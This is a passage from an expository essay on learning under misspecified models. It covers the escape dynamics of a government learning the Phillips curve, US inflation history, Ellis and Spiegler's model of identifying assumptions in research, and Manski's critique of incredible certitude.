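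| Line it believes | Inflation target | Unemployment it expects | Average unemployment it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5-\pi$ | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5 |
| $7.5-\pi$ | 3.75 | 3.75 | 5 |
| $8.75-\pi$ | 4.38 | 4.38 | 5 |
| $10-\pi$ (long run) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5 |

At 5% inflation the government gets what it expects, and this is the model's only self-confirming equilibrium. The inflation has not lowered average unemployment, which would also have been 5% if the government had committed itself to zero inflation. Its loss, ignoring the shocks, would then have been 25 instead of 50. But the government believes that zero inflation would bring 10% unemployment and a loss of 100.

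The government's line is a better guide than this suggests. QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, a lecture in an online course that Sargent co-writes, points out that the line is the true curve with expected inflation held at 5%. If the government cut inflation to 4% without warning, unemployment would rise to 6% as long as people still expected 5% inflation. The government's only mistake is to assume that people will always expect 5%.

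Even a government that understood the economy could end up at 5% inflation. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government that cannot bind itself is tempted to inflate a little more than people expect, until they expect so much that the temptation disappears, which in this example happens at 5%. So the false belief harms only a government that could make a promise and be believed.

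### Running the regression the other way

The government could instead regress inflation on unemployment, then invert the fitted line to estimate how much extra inflation comes with lower unemployment. QuantEcon calls this the Keynesian direction of fit, and calls regressing unemployment on inflation the classical direction. Switching from the classical to the Keynesian direction doubles inflation.

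If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the unemployment and inflation shocks, the slope of the reversed regression is

$$\beta=-\frac{\theta\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\theta^2\sigma_2^2}$$

With both at 0.3, as in Sargent's example, $\beta$ is −0.5. A month with one point more unemployment has half a point less inflation on average. Turning this round, the government concludes that one point of inflation buys two points of unemployment, when a surprise of one point really buys one. At that apparent bargain it inflates more, and it stops only at 10%, believing that $U=25-2\pi$. The general formula for its inflation rate is

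$$\theta U^*\left(1+\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\theta^2\sigma_2^2}\right)$$

so if the unemployment shocks were twice as large, inflation would reach 25%.

Each regression relies on an assumption about the noise. The classical regression assumes that the other causes of unemployment are unrelated to inflation, which is true in this economy. The Keynesian regression assumes that the other causes of inflation are unrelated to unemployment. This is false, because surprise inflation moves unemployment directly. As long as the target doesn't change, both lines describe the same cloud of points, and no one can tell from those points which assumption is right.

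QuantEcon also works through the reverse case, in which the government understands the economy and the public has the wrong model. People adjust their forecast of inflation by a fixed fraction of their last error, and choose the fraction that fits the data best. A government that knows this can see that low inflation today will lower expectations tomorrow. If it values each period at 97% of the one before, inflation averages about 1.6%, and the public's forecasts are only slightly worse than the best possible ones. But this low inflation depends on a fine detail of the model people use to choose that fraction, and a very small change to that detail brings inflation back to 5%.

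### When the trade-off seems to vanish

A government that suspects the economy is changing has reason to trust recent data more than old data. Suppose that each new observation gets a fixed weight $\varepsilon$, called the gain, and that the weight of everything older shrinks by the same proportion. With a gain of 0.02, an observation from 34 periods ago counts for half as much as the latest one. Write $b_t=(c_t,s_t)$ for the government's line and $z_t=(1,\pi_t)$. After each period it updates

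$$R_{t+1}=R_t+\varepsilon\,(z_tz_t'-R_t),\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t+\varepsilon R_{t+1}^{-1}z_t\,(U_t-z_t'b_t)$$

The last bracket is its latest forecast error. $R$ is a running record of where inflation has been and how much it has varied. If inflation has hardly moved for a long time, a single observation away from the usual level can tilt the line a lot.

On average these revisions pull the government towards 5% inflation, as the stability theorems for a learner with a fixed model would suggest. But because new data always carry weight, its estimates never settle completely. Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, worked out what happens when an unusual run of shocks knocks them away. To find which shocks do this most efficiently, they let each shock be either +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability. An escape then goes like this (the figures in steps 2 to 5 are an illustration):

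1. The target has been 5% for a long time, so all the evidence for a slope of −1 comes from the government's own small misses.
2. By chance, there is a run of periods in which the two shocks have the same sign. Inflation overshoots to 5.3%, which should cut unemployment to 4.7%, but a bad shock puts it back to 5%. Inflation undershoots to 4.7%, and a good shock cancels the rise. Unemployment no longer seems to respond to inflation, and the estimated slope flattens to −0.8.
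3. Lower unemployment now looks more expensive, so the government cuts its target to 4.4%. It expects unemployment of 5.5%.
4. The public expects 4.4% inflation, and unemployment stays at 5%. The government's records now contain one cloud of points at 5% inflation and another at 4.4%, both centred on 5% unemployment. If the clouds carry equal weight, the line through them has a slope of −0.49, even if the shocks have gone back to normal.
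5. With that slope, the best target is 2.9%. Unemployment again fails to rise, the line flattens further, and inflation falls almost to zero.

So the government needs luck only to start cutting inflation. After that, each cut gives it better evidence for cutting again than it had for making that cut.

A run in which the two shocks have opposite signs is equally likely, and it makes the trade-off look better and pushes inflation up. But any change in the target, up or down, adds observations with different inflation and the same average unemployment. These flatten the estimated line and make the trade-off look worse, which speeds up a cut in the target and slows a rise. According to calculations in QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation*, a lecture on the 2002 paper, an unbroken run of shocks with opposite signs takes 25 times as long to move the government's beliefs by a given amount as a run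 with matching signs. Inflation fell in all 2,400 of the lecture's simulated escapes.

Cho and colleagues call the 5% equilibrium an "experimentation trap". The government would have to vary its target to learn that expected inflation does nothing, but it has no reason to do so until it begins to suspect this. The woman who kept betting on green was in the same position, except that she could never learn about black by chance. This government sometimes runs a useful experiment by accident, because it changes its policy every time its estimates change.

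The government escapes to another false belief, that inflation has no effect on unemployment, although surprise inflation still does. This belief leads it to the best policy available, but the data collected under that policy undermine the belief. Once the target has settled near zero, the records from the years of high inflation count for less in the government's estimates, and soon the only variation left comes from surprises. The government again estimates a slope of −1 and starts to exploit it, and inflation gradually rises back towards 5%.

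In a richer version of the model, the government's regression also includes inflation and unemployment from the previous two periods. During an escape, this government can learn that there is a trade-off in the short run but none in the long run, which is closer to the truth. A patient government that believes this also cuts inflation almost to zero. In simulations by Cho and colleagues, governments with the richer model escaped sooner at every gain, even though the extra terms don't improve their predictions at the 5% equilibrium.

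### How long an escape takes

Cho and colleagues used the theory of large deviations, which deals with the probabilities of very unlikely events. They showed that as the gain shrinks towards zero, the average wait for an escape grows exponentially, like

$$e^{S/\varepsilon}$$

where $S$ measures how improbable a run of shocks the most likely escape requires. For the simple model they put $S$ at about 0.0005. Read on its own, the theorem suggests that escapes are rare. QuantEcon simulated 400 governments at each gain and found otherwise:

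| Weight on each new observation | Average periods until first escape |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 28 |
| 0.02 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 174 |
| 0.005 | 406 |

Halving the gain roughly doubles the wait. The exponential factor is only 1.025 at a gain of 0.02, and it starts to matter at gains around 0.0002, far below any these models use. The government's target is always returning to the equilibrium but is hardly ever there. In one simulation of 20,000 periods with a gain of 0.02, the target was above 4% only a tenth of the time and averaged 2.5%.

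Once an escape is under way, its speed also depends on the size of the shocks. With a gain of 0.02, an unbroken run of the helpful shocks would bring inflation close to zero in about 17 periods. If the government's misses were 50% larger, it would take 37, because the misses reveal the slope of −1, and larger ones keep revealing it while the target moves. Making the shocks to unemployment 50% larger instead would shorten the time slightly, to 14 periods. QuantEcon warns against using these figures to judge how often escapes begin.

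Even a government that gives all its data equal weight can remain vulnerable to this for a very long time, although each new observation counts for less than the last and its estimates must eventually converge. QuantEcon simulated 500 such governments for 20,000 periods, starting each at the 5% equilibrium as if it had already seen 100 observations. At the end, 85% had targets more than one percentage point away from 5%. When the governments instead ran the regression the Keynesian way and started at 10% inflation, none ended more than a point away from 10%. Changes in the target add noise to the dependent variable in the Keynesian regression but don't change the slope, so these governments are much less likely to lose their belief, even though it is the worse one.

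In some models of this type, the government does not return to high inflation. Christopher Sims in 1988 and Heetaik Chung in 1990 ran simulations in which a government escaped once and then stayed near zero inflation, apparently for good. Sargent and Williams examined the discrepancy in *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation*, and QuantEcon attributes it to what the government assumes about how its coefficients drift. Escapes also occur in models without a government. *Escape Dynamics in Learning Models* (2018) describes a monopolist estimating demand for its product, whose beliefs repeatedly leave the only equilibrium when shocks to its costs and to demand are correlated.

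### Did this happen in the United States?

US inflation peaked twice in the 1970s and early 1980s, then fell quickly after Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in 1979. QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics* likens the sudden cuts in the simulations to Volcker's arrival. On this account, Volcker's policy was an escape from a high-inflation equilibrium.

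Chung and Sargent had each tried to fit the model to US history, but their simulated governments cut inflation much earlier than the real one did. Sargent, Williams and Zha (2004), in *Shocks and Government Beliefs*, got a far better fit to monthly data from 1960 to 2003 by also estimating how changeable the government thinks the economy is. Their model's monthly inflation forecasts were typically off by 0.23 points, compared with 0.36 to 0.40 for two standard statistical models. A version in which the government runs the Keynesian regression did worse than either, with a typical error of 0.48 points.

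In their account, shocks in the early 1970s led the Federal Reserve to believe that lowering inflation would raise unemployment a great deal, and later shocks led it to believe that the rise would be very small. To test how much these beliefs mattered, they held them fixed at different dates. They found that the United States would have avoided most of both surges in inflation if the Federal Reserve had kept its beliefs of January 1964, and that inflation would have stayed at around 10% if it had kept those of December 1973.

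But this account differs from the one in Sargent's book. Sargent and colleagues estimate that surprise inflation has almost no effect on unemployment, so a government in equilibrium has almost no trade-off to exploit. Their formula puts equilibrium inflation at about 2.1%, close to their model's ideal of 2%. On these estimates, the high inflation of the 1970s was a long departure from equilibrium, and the 1980s were a return to it. They say their estimates give little support to the idea that escapes of the kind described in 2002 explain the inflation record.

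The model fits well partly because Sargent and colleagues chose the government's view of how fast the economy changes so that its beliefs would explain its policy. When they estimated that view from inflation and unemployment alone, the government saw hardly any trade-off in the 1970s, and the model missed both peaks. Their explanation therefore works only if the Federal Reserve reacted to the latest figures much more strongly than those figures justified. They think it did, and cite the transcripts of its meetings and a study showing that its staff's main model changed considerably between 1996 and 2003. This evidence offers some support, though the study covers a period long after the 1970s.

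In *Why Inflation Rose and Fell*, Primiceri (2005) also models a government that learns, and likewise finds that the self-confirming equilibrium has low inflation. In his model, inflation stays high for years when policymakers underestimate the natural rate of unemployment and the persistence of inflation at the same time. They first aim for an unemployment rate that is too low. As inflation builds up, they come to think that lowering it would require too much unemployment. Primiceri reports that the model accounts well for policy and inflation after World War II.

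Timothy Cogley and Sargent gave a third version in 2005. Their government weighs three models of the Phillips curve, one of which has no lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. As Sargent and colleagues summarise it, the government can be nearly convinced that this model is right and still not act on it. If another model predicts that cutting inflation would be disastrous, even a tiny probability that it is right is enough to make the government wait. Better evidence does not help much until it has almost ruled out the model that predicts disaster.

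All three agree that beliefs drove policy, and there is evidence for this outside the models. Romer and Romer (2002), in *The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy*, documented how policymakers' views of the economy changed over fifty years, and concluded that the large changes in policy resulted mostly from these changes of view. Others explain the same history with little or no learning:

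- Michael Parkin and Peter Ireland argued that the government stayed at the equilibrium throughout, and that the equilibrium moved. In Sargent's example, a rise in the natural rate from 5% to 6% would raise inflation from 5% to 6%.
- Romer and Romer (2024) found that attempts to reduce inflation succeeded when policymakers were strongly committed to them, as in 1958 and from 1979 to 1981, and failed when they were not, as in 1968 and 1978.
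- *Monetary-Fiscal Policy Mix and Agents' Beliefs* attributes the inflation of the 1970s to government budgets that the Federal Reserve accommodated. Inflation fell two years after Volcker changed course, when fiscal policy came into line. The beliefs that matter in this account are the public's, and inflation would have stayed low if people had been confident that the change would last.

The second of these is harder to separate from the learning story than it looks. According to Romer and Romer, policymakers in 1978 wanted no more than a mild slowdown and believed that monetary policy could not reduce inflation on its own. Someone who believes that has little reason to commit to a painful attempt, and if she makes half-hearted attempts that fail, they will seem to confirm her belief.

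Inflation also became much steadier after the 1970s. To explain this, Ellison and Yates, in *Escaping Nash and Volatile Inflation*, extended Sargent's model by letting the government respond to some shocks as they happen. The government adjusts inflation to offset these shocks until it stops believing in the trade-off. In their model an escape is more likely when there are few such shocks, because each one the government offsets makes the necessary coincidence more complicated. QuantEcon points out that the calm of the mid-1980s came too late to fit this account. Inflation came down between 1980 and 1982, when shocks were unusually large.

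Sims complained that nobody had put these explanations into one statistical framework and worked out how probable each is. Sargent and colleagues agreed that this would be worth doing. Until someone does it, a model's fit to one rise and one fall is weak evidence for that model, because several different models fit them.

### Testing the model as well as its numbers

Sargent's government constantly re-estimates its line but never asks whether a line of that kind is the right model. In *Learning and Model Validation* (2015), In-Koo Cho and Kenneth Kasa studied a government that also tests its model. It has a list of models and uses one at a time. Each period it updates that model's coefficients and runs a statistical test for signs that the model is wrong. If the model passes, the government bases its policy on it; otherwise, it picks another from the list. This government is stricter than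 the learner in Ba's work, who keeps a bad model until a rival does clearly better.

Cho and Kasa showed that as the gain gets smaller, the government ends up using one model almost all the time. They identified this model using the same large-deviation methods that give the waiting time for an escape. It is the model whose failure requires the most improbable run of shocks when the government is acting on it, so it need not be true.

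In Sargent's example, the government's line predicts unemployment as well as any model could at 5% inflation, so it would fail such a test only through bad luck. Early in an escape it does much worse, predicting 5.5% unemployment when the average is still 5%. If the government then switched to a model in which inflation has no effect on unemployment, it would set a target of zero inflation and predict average unemployment correctly. That model would pass a test based only on the average, but it would fail one that also measured the link between forecast errors and inflation, because unemployment would still dip whenever inflation came in above target. A model that included the public's expectations would pass both tests at any rate of inflation, but the government could switch to it only if somebody had already put it on the list of alternatives.

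## An economist who must make an assumption before she can use her data

Sargent's government got two different estimates of how much extra inflation lower unemployment would bring from the same figures, because its two regressions relied on different assumptions about what else moves inflation and unemployment. Economists call these identifying assumptions, meaning assumptions that let a researcher answer a question she could not settle from the data alone. For example, pupils in small classes may do better because small classes help, or because schools put their strongest pupils in them. An economist cannot tell which from test scores alone. If she assumes that schools assigned pupils to classes at random, she can read the whole difference in scores as the effect of class size.

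Economists argue about whether such an assumption is plausible for a particular study. Once they have accepted the study, they tend to quote its result without the doubts. Ellis and Spiegler (2025), in *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*, modelled what a field comes to believe if it works this way. A single researcher stands for the whole field. She wants to know some fixed quantity, such as the effect of class size, and in each period she goes through these steps:

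1. A possible study comes up, and she sees how far its circumstances depart from her identifying assumption.
2. Using her current beliefs, she predicts the results twice, once for the actual circumstances and once as if the assumption held. The KL divergence between the two predictions measures how implausible the assumption is.
3. If the divergence is above a fixed limit $K$, she passes over the study and learns nothing from it.
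4. If it is $K$ or less, she looks at the result and updates by Bayes' rule as if the assumption were exactly true.

Steps 2 and 3 make this a belief-data loop, because her beliefs decide which studies count. She goes wrong in step 4. She knew when she accepted the study that the assumption was only roughly true, but she never takes that into account again. Ellis and Spiegler admit this is extreme. Their evidence is casual observation of their own profession, where seminar audiences and referees argue about a study's assumptions before publication, but later papers that cite it rarely reopen the argument.

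### A contaminated experiment

Suppose an economist wants to know how generous people are when nobody is watching. She lets participants share money with a stranger, but some of them give more because they want the experimenter to think well of them. Ellis and Spiegler call this second motive friction. Each study gives the result

$$s=b+\theta f+\varepsilon$$

where $b$ is the effect she wants to know, $f$ is the strength of the friction, $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 1, and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is how badly the design lets the friction in. She knows $\theta$ for each study but not $b$ or $f$. Her identifying assumption is that $\theta$ is zero.

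Let her belief about the effect be a bell curve with variance $v$, and her belief about the friction a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $w$. The divergence in step 2 is then

$$\frac12\left[\frac{\theta^2(w+m^2)}{1+v}-\ln\left(1+\frac{\theta^2w}{1+v}\right)\right]$$

Suppose $m=0$ and $w=1$, so she has no idea which way the friction goes, and $K$ is about 0.0134. This is a tolerant standard for a single study, because one result from a study at the limit would shift the odds between "some friction" and "no friction" by only slightly more than 1% on average. She then accepts a study if $\theta$ is at most $\frac12\sqrt{1+v}$. If all values of $\theta$ are equally common, this cut-off is also the share of studies she accepts.

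| Studies accepted so far | Variance of her belief about the effect | Cut-off for $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 |

She becomes stricter as she learns. While she is unsure about the effect, she expects widely scattered results anyway, and a little friction would hardly scatter them further. Once she thinks she knows the effect, she expects the results to fall close together, so the same amount of friction would scatter them noticeably.

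Even with her higher standards, she reaches the wrong answer. Suppose the true effect is 1 and the friction is 2. In the long run she accepts studies with $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5. Their average $\theta$ is 0.25, so their results average $1+0.25\times2=1.5$, and she becomes certain that the effect is 1.5. After 99 accepted studies, the standard deviation of her belief is 0.1, so the truth is already about five standard deviations from her estimate.

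In this example, her belief converges to 1.5 with probability one, whatever the early results. If she accepted every study and still assumed away the friction, her estimate would be worse, ending up at 2.

What does help is doubt about the friction. If the variance of her belief about it were 4 instead of 1, her long-run cut-off would fall to 0.25 and she would put the effect at 1.25. (Ellis and Spiegler's text has this the wrong way round and says that the bias grows with her uncertainty about the friction. Their formula implies that it shrinks.)

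A learner who applied Bayes' rule properly could never predict which way her estimate was about to move, because she would already have moved it, but this researcher can. Suppose she expects a friction of 1 and comes across a study with $\theta$ of 0.1. She expects its result to be 0.1 above her current estimate, so she knows that accepting the study will probably raise her estimate for a reason unrelated to generosity. She accepts it anyway and then treats the rise as evidence about generosity.

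### When standards rise, and when they stay put

Ellis and Spiegler proved that a researcher's standards are never certain to fall. If some result would lead her to accept a kind of study that she now rejects, another possible result would lead her to reject a kind that she now accepts. (This holds whenever a more contaminated study always looks less plausible, as in all their examples.) The proof relies on the convexity of divergence. Averaged over the results she would expect if her assumption were true, the assumption will look at least as implausible after a result as it does today. So although research is certain to slow down in the generosity experiments, it can never be certain to speed up.

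In other settings the rate never changes. In the class-size example, suppose schools put struggling pupils into small classes, so that pupils from advantaged families are more often in large ones. Family advantage is then a confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Let $\theta$ be how strongly a school system sorts pupils this way. The economist assumes there is no such sorting.

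Sorting affects who is in which class. The effect of class size shows up only later, in how scores respond to the class a pupil is in. So nothing she learns about the effect changes how implausible she finds it to ignore the sorting, and her cut-off doesn't change. Ellis and Spiegler proved more generally that a researcher's cut-off stays constant if the quantities she is learning about don't affect any observation that the study's circumstances influence directly. The generosity experiment fails this condition because the effect and the friction both influence the same observation.

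A constant standard is no more accurate than a rising one. Suppose that, with all variables measured in standard deviations, a larger class lowers scores by 0.2, advantage raises them by 0.5, and the correlation between advantage and class size is 0.6 under full sorting. If she accepts studies with $\theta$ up to 0.8, their average $\theta$ is 0.4, and the sorting adds $0.4\times0.6\times0.5=0.12$ to her estimate. She concludes that a larger class lowers scores by only 0.08.

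The same result applies to instrumental variables, one of the most common methods in economics. The economist looks for something that changes class size but has no other connection with test scores, such as a grant for hiring teachers. She divides the grant's association with scores by its association with class size. Her identifying assumption is that the grant is unrelated to family advantage.

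Suppose the assumption is nearly true, and the correlation between the grant and advantage is 0.05. If the correlation between the grant and class size is −0.5, her estimate is 0.05 too low. If that correlation is only −0.1, her estimate is 0.25 too low, because she divides by a smaller number. But in the model, the assumption's plausibility depends only on how closely she thinks the grant is tied to advantage. She therefore applies the same standard in both cases, although the error is five times as large in the second.

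### Why the final answer is almost always wrong

Ellis and Spiegler adapted Berk's theorem and the work on Berk-Nash equilibrium to find the stable beliefs in their model. Under the identifying assumption, a belief is stable only if no other answer better fits the studies that the researcher accepts while she holds that belief.

They then asked how often such a belief is true. Under some technical conditions, every stable belief assigns probability 1 to a single answer. At most a tiny adjustment turns any model that meets those conditions into one where that answer is wrong in almost every possible state of the world. The economist would be right only if the contamination in the accepted studies cancelled out exactly, which in the generosity experiments happens only if there is no friction at all.

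### Two answers to a yes-or-no question

So far, only the researcher's certainty has influenced which studies she accepts. When results are yes or no, her estimate matters too, and she can then end up with more than one answer.

Suppose she asks people whether they would hand in a lost wallet, and 80% would. A share $\theta$ of participants in each study misread the question, and only 20% of these say yes. She does not know the 20% figure, and her best guess for it is 50%. As before, all values of $\theta$ are equally common, $K$ is 0.01, and she assumes that $\theta$ is zero.

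| Her estimate | Cut-off for $\theta$ | Share of yes answers in the studies she accepts | Her estimate then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 50% | stays |
| 55% | 1.00 | 50% | falls |
| 60% | 0.70 | 59% | falls |
| 65% | 0.46 | 66% | rises |
| 70% | 0.33 | 70% | stays |
| 80% | 0.19 | 74% | falls |

If she thinks that half of all people would return the wallet, she expects the same answers from those who understood the question as from those who did not. Misreading then seems harmless, so she accepts every study, however bad. Together the studies average 50%, which confirms her estimate. If she thinks the figure is 70%, she expects misreading to visibly distort the results, so she accepts only the better studies, and those average 70%. Both beliefs are stable, with a tipping point between them at about 61%. Even if she started with the true figure, her estimate would drift down to 70%.

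Luck does matter here. With a uniform prior her first estimate is 50%, and a single yes would take it to 67% while a single no would take it to 33%, so the first few answers can decide where she ends up. Her standards can also loosen, since a run of no answers that brings her estimate down towards 50% makes her less choosy. (Ellis and Spiegler write that the cut-off rises with her estimate, but by their formula it falls as the estimate moves away from one half in either direction.)

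A stricter limit improves the better of the two beliefs without removing the worse one. If $K$ is 0.001, the higher stable belief is about 78%, close to the truth. The belief in 50% also remains stable, as Ellis and Spiegler proved it would for any $K$, but the tipping point is now only just above it, at about 52%. With so strict a limit, the trap exists only because good and bad studies together happen to average almost exactly 50%. If 30% of those who misread the question said yes, instead of 20%, the average would be 55%. A researcher with $K$ at 0.001 would then notice the problem and reach 78% from any starting point.

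### Methods that make themselves look better

Ellis and Spiegler also let the researcher choose between two identifying assumptions. She wants to know what people earn from freelance work, but she sees only the incomes of those who took it up. Some of them went freelance because they have more drive, which also raises their income. Let $\theta$ be the chance that drive, rather than something unrelated to income, influenced a person's decision. Some people were also offered a start-up grant, which made them more likely to go freelance.

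She can assume that drive had nothing to do with who went freelance, and use the incomes without correction. The participants who judged risky projects by the ones that had gone ahead in effect made this assumption without knowing it. Or she can allow for drive and assume that the grant has no direct effect on income. People without a grant need more drive to go freelance, so she can use the income gap between freelancers with and without a grant to estimate how much drive affects income. This second method simplifies one that the economist James Heckman published in 1979. In each dataset, she uses whichever assumption has the smaller divergence.

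An example shows how using each method can strengthen the case for using it. Suppose a person with average drive and no grant earns 10 (in thousands of euros), each standard deviation of drive adds 4, and the grant's conditions reduce income by 1. In a dataset with $\theta$ of 0.5, freelancers without the grant average 11.6 and those with it average 9.6.

| | Truth | If she assumes drive played no part | If she assumes the grant has no direct effect |
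|---|---|---|---|
| Income with average drive and no grant | 10 | 11.6 | 8.4 |
| Direct effect of the grant | −1 | −2.0 | 0 (assumed) |
| Effect of drive | 4 | learns nothing | 7.9 |

If she ignores drive, she attributes the whole gap to the grant. The grant's direct effect then looks twice as large as it is, so assuming it has none becomes even less attractive. If she ignores the grant's direct effect, she attributes the whole gap to drive, and ignoring drive then seems reckless. Two economists who started with different methods could keep disagreeing about these data, each with better reasons than before for her original method.

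Ellis and Spiegler point out that this depends on the true values. If the grant raised income by 1, the two groups would average 11.6 each. An economist who ignored drive would find that the grant has almost no direct effect, which is what the other method assumes. One who ignored the direct effect would find that drive hardly matters. Each finding would push the economist towards the other method, much as the medical researcher with two self-defeating theories kept changing treatments.

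The reinforcement also doesn't have to last forever. Ellis and Spiegler proved that, whatever she believes, she always assumes away the influence of drive in datasets where $\theta$ is close enough to zero. These datasets give her nearly unbiased evidence about the grant. But if she strongly prefers the other method, she will seldom use them, so a mistaken belief about the grant can take a long time to correct.

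### Splitting a sum into two parts

In their last example, which doesn't depend on bad studies, a researcher wants to know two quantities, but each observation shows only their sum plus noise. Each time, she fixes the quantity she is surer about at her best estimate and uses the next observation to update the other.

Ellis and Spiegler offer this as a metaphor for calibration, a method in which macroeconomists set some of a model's numbers in advance and use data to find the rest. Suppose the true sum is 2, her belief about each quantity starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise happens to be zero every time:

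| Observations | First quantity | Second quantity | Variance of each belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 and 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1.22 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| No limit | 1.29 | 0.71 | 0 |

She gets the sum right and becomes certain of both parts, although her data contain no information about how to divide the sum between them. The first quantity ends up larger only because she updated it first, and starting with the other one would have swapped the two numbers. When the data are noisy, the earliest observations permanently affect the split, so two researchers who saw the same results in a different order would never agree on it.

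A learner who applied Bayes' rule to both quantities at once would estimate each at 1. She would also remain uncertain, because the variance of each belief would never fall below 0.5. This researcher becomes certain because she uses the same data twice. Each time she updates her belief about one quantity, she treats the other as known, even though her estimate of it came from the same observations. A macroeconomist who took the value she holds fixed from a separate source of data would avoid the problem.

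### Putting the studies together

In the generosity example, the researcher's records already contain everything she needs. Studies with $\theta$ of 0.1 average 1.2, and studies with $\theta$ of 0.4 average 1.8. The average rises by 0.6 when $\theta$ rises by 0.3, so the friction must be $0.6/0.3 = 2$. Subtracting $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ from 1.2 gives the correct effect, 1.

Ellis and Spiegler call this triangulation and acknowledge that it would make identifying assumptions unnecessary in most of their examples. They rule it out because the researcher does not know which studies will come later and cannot repeat earlier ones. Their other reason is that, in the research practice they are familiar with, economists judge separately whether each study can answer the question.

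The first reason is weak, because she can draw a line through results she already has without predicting future studies or repeating old ones. The second is a fair description of how a referee treats a single paper, but people who combine studies professionally often allow for differences in quality. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) describes one such method, which Turner and colleagues published in 2009. Assessors use a checklist to judge how biased each study is likely to be, and then weight the studies accordingly. *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation* (2022) lists several methods that estimate the size of the bias from features of the studies, such as their design or how many participants dropped out.

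Ellis and Spiegler suggest another reading of their model elsewhere in the paper, and it gives a better reason for the exclusion. Perhaps $\theta$ stands for details that the person who ran a study understands but cannot convey to anyone else. Other economists then know that the study passed the test but not by how much, so they have no value to compare with a threshold. But on this reading the model applies only to fields that cannot record how good their studies are, and it would stop applying to a field that found a way to do so.

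Suppose that 500 studies are available and ignore the researcher's initial belief. Her options compare as follows:

| What she does | Average estimate (truth is 1) | Typical error she expects | Typical error she makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts $\theta$ up to 0.5, assumes no friction | 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Accepts $\theta$ up to 0.1, assumes no friction | 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Fits a line through all 500 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

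The second row shows that she could do much better by being stricter, without combining anything. With more studies to choose from, she could be stricter still, and her estimate would approach the truth. She cannot do this in the model because $K$ never changes. Ellis and Spiegler say that $K$ may reflect the costs and benefits of research, which they leave out of the model. But the benefit of accepting one more mediocre study surely falls once she has hundreds of good ones, and a researcher who saw this would lower $K$ as she went along.

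Giving worse studies less weight does not remove the bias. If she used all 500 studies and weighted each by $1-\theta$, her estimate would average 1.67, which is worse than if she ignored the bad half. To remove the bias, she has to estimate it, as she does by fitting the line.

The line also depends on assumptions, one of which is that she scores the studies correctly. If she scored every $\theta$ 0.1 too low, she would put the effect at 1.2. If half the variation in her scores were random error, she would see only half the slope and put the effect at 1.5, no better than in the first row.

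The line also assumes that the studies differ only in how much friction they have. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (2017) points out that experiments and observational studies often differ in other ways, including whom they sample, how they carry out the treatment and what they measure. Suppose there is no friction, but the cleanest experiments use students, for whom the effect is 1, while the messiest use the general public, for whom it is 3. The results could look just like those above. The economist would then report an effect of 1 and wrongly attribute the difference between students and the general public to friction.

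She can rely less on such assumptions by including some studies known to be sound. *Data Integration in Causal Inference* (2021) reviews methods that use a randomised trial to estimate the bias in observational data and correct for it. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) combines one experiment with many observational studies and estimates how their biases are distributed. It also notes that earlier methods for combining experimental and observational evidence have to assume something about how the two are related. Combining studies therefore replaces one identifying assumption with another, though the new one is usually weaker. She can also check part of the new assumption, for instance by seeing whether the results lie along a line, whereas she cannot check the assumption that there is no friction.

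### Manski's objection to certainty

The econometrician Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should claim less. He calls unwarranted confidence "incredible certitude", a term Ellis and Spiegler use for the long-run beliefs in their model. Manski's *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* distinguishes six practices that produce it, two of which occur in the model. Conventional certitude is general acceptance of a claim that may well be false, as when a whole field settles on an effect of 1.5. In dueling certitudes, experts make confident and contradictory claims because they started from different assumptions, as the two economists who studied freelancers did.

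His alternative is to make only assumptions that are easy to believe and to report the range of answers they allow. In the generosity example, the economist might assume that the friction is between 0 and 3. The studies she accepts in the long run have an average estimate of 1.5 and an average $\theta$ of 0.25, so the effect is between 0.75 and 1.5. If she used only studies with $\theta$ up to 0.1, the range would be 0.95 to 1.1. Both ranges contain the true effect, and she gets the narrower one by using better studies, without assuming that they are perfect.

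A range can be wrong too. If the friction were 4, her accepted studies would average 2, and she would report a range of 1.25 to 2, which leaves out the true effect. But a reader who thinks the friction could be 4 can see where the range came from and widen it, which they couldn't do if she reported only 1.5.

She could also express her doubt about the friction as a probability and update it with Bayes' rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which applies Manski's criticism to missing data, objects that researchers seldom have a credible basis for choosing such probabilities. This matters less in the generosity experiments, where $\theta$ varies and she can see it, because the results would eventually outweigh almost any starting belief about the friction. When she is splitting a sum, no amount of data would do so, and the Bayesian's estimate of 1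 for each part only repeats her initial belief that neither was likely to be larger.

Economists often explain false certainty by incentives, since a definite number attracts more attention than a range. Manski (2020), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, examined the arguments behind this explanation and concluded that they justify false precision in a few limited contexts at most. In Ellis and Spiegler's model, the certainty has a different source. The researcher gains nothing by sounding sure, and she judges every study honestly before she accepts it. She becomes certain only because, once she accepts a study, she uses its result without taking her doubts into account. If false certainty arises this way, removing the reward for definite answers would not be enough to prevent it.

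Ellis and Spiegler also give three reasons why a field might want identifying assumptions. The assumptions are easy to state, they spare everyone from tracking many uncertainties at once, and they help people agree, because under the assumption the evidence alone determines the answer. Their own examples weaken the third reason, since two groups of economists who asked about lost wallets could settle on different answers, 50% and 70%, even with unlimited evidence and the same identifying assumption.

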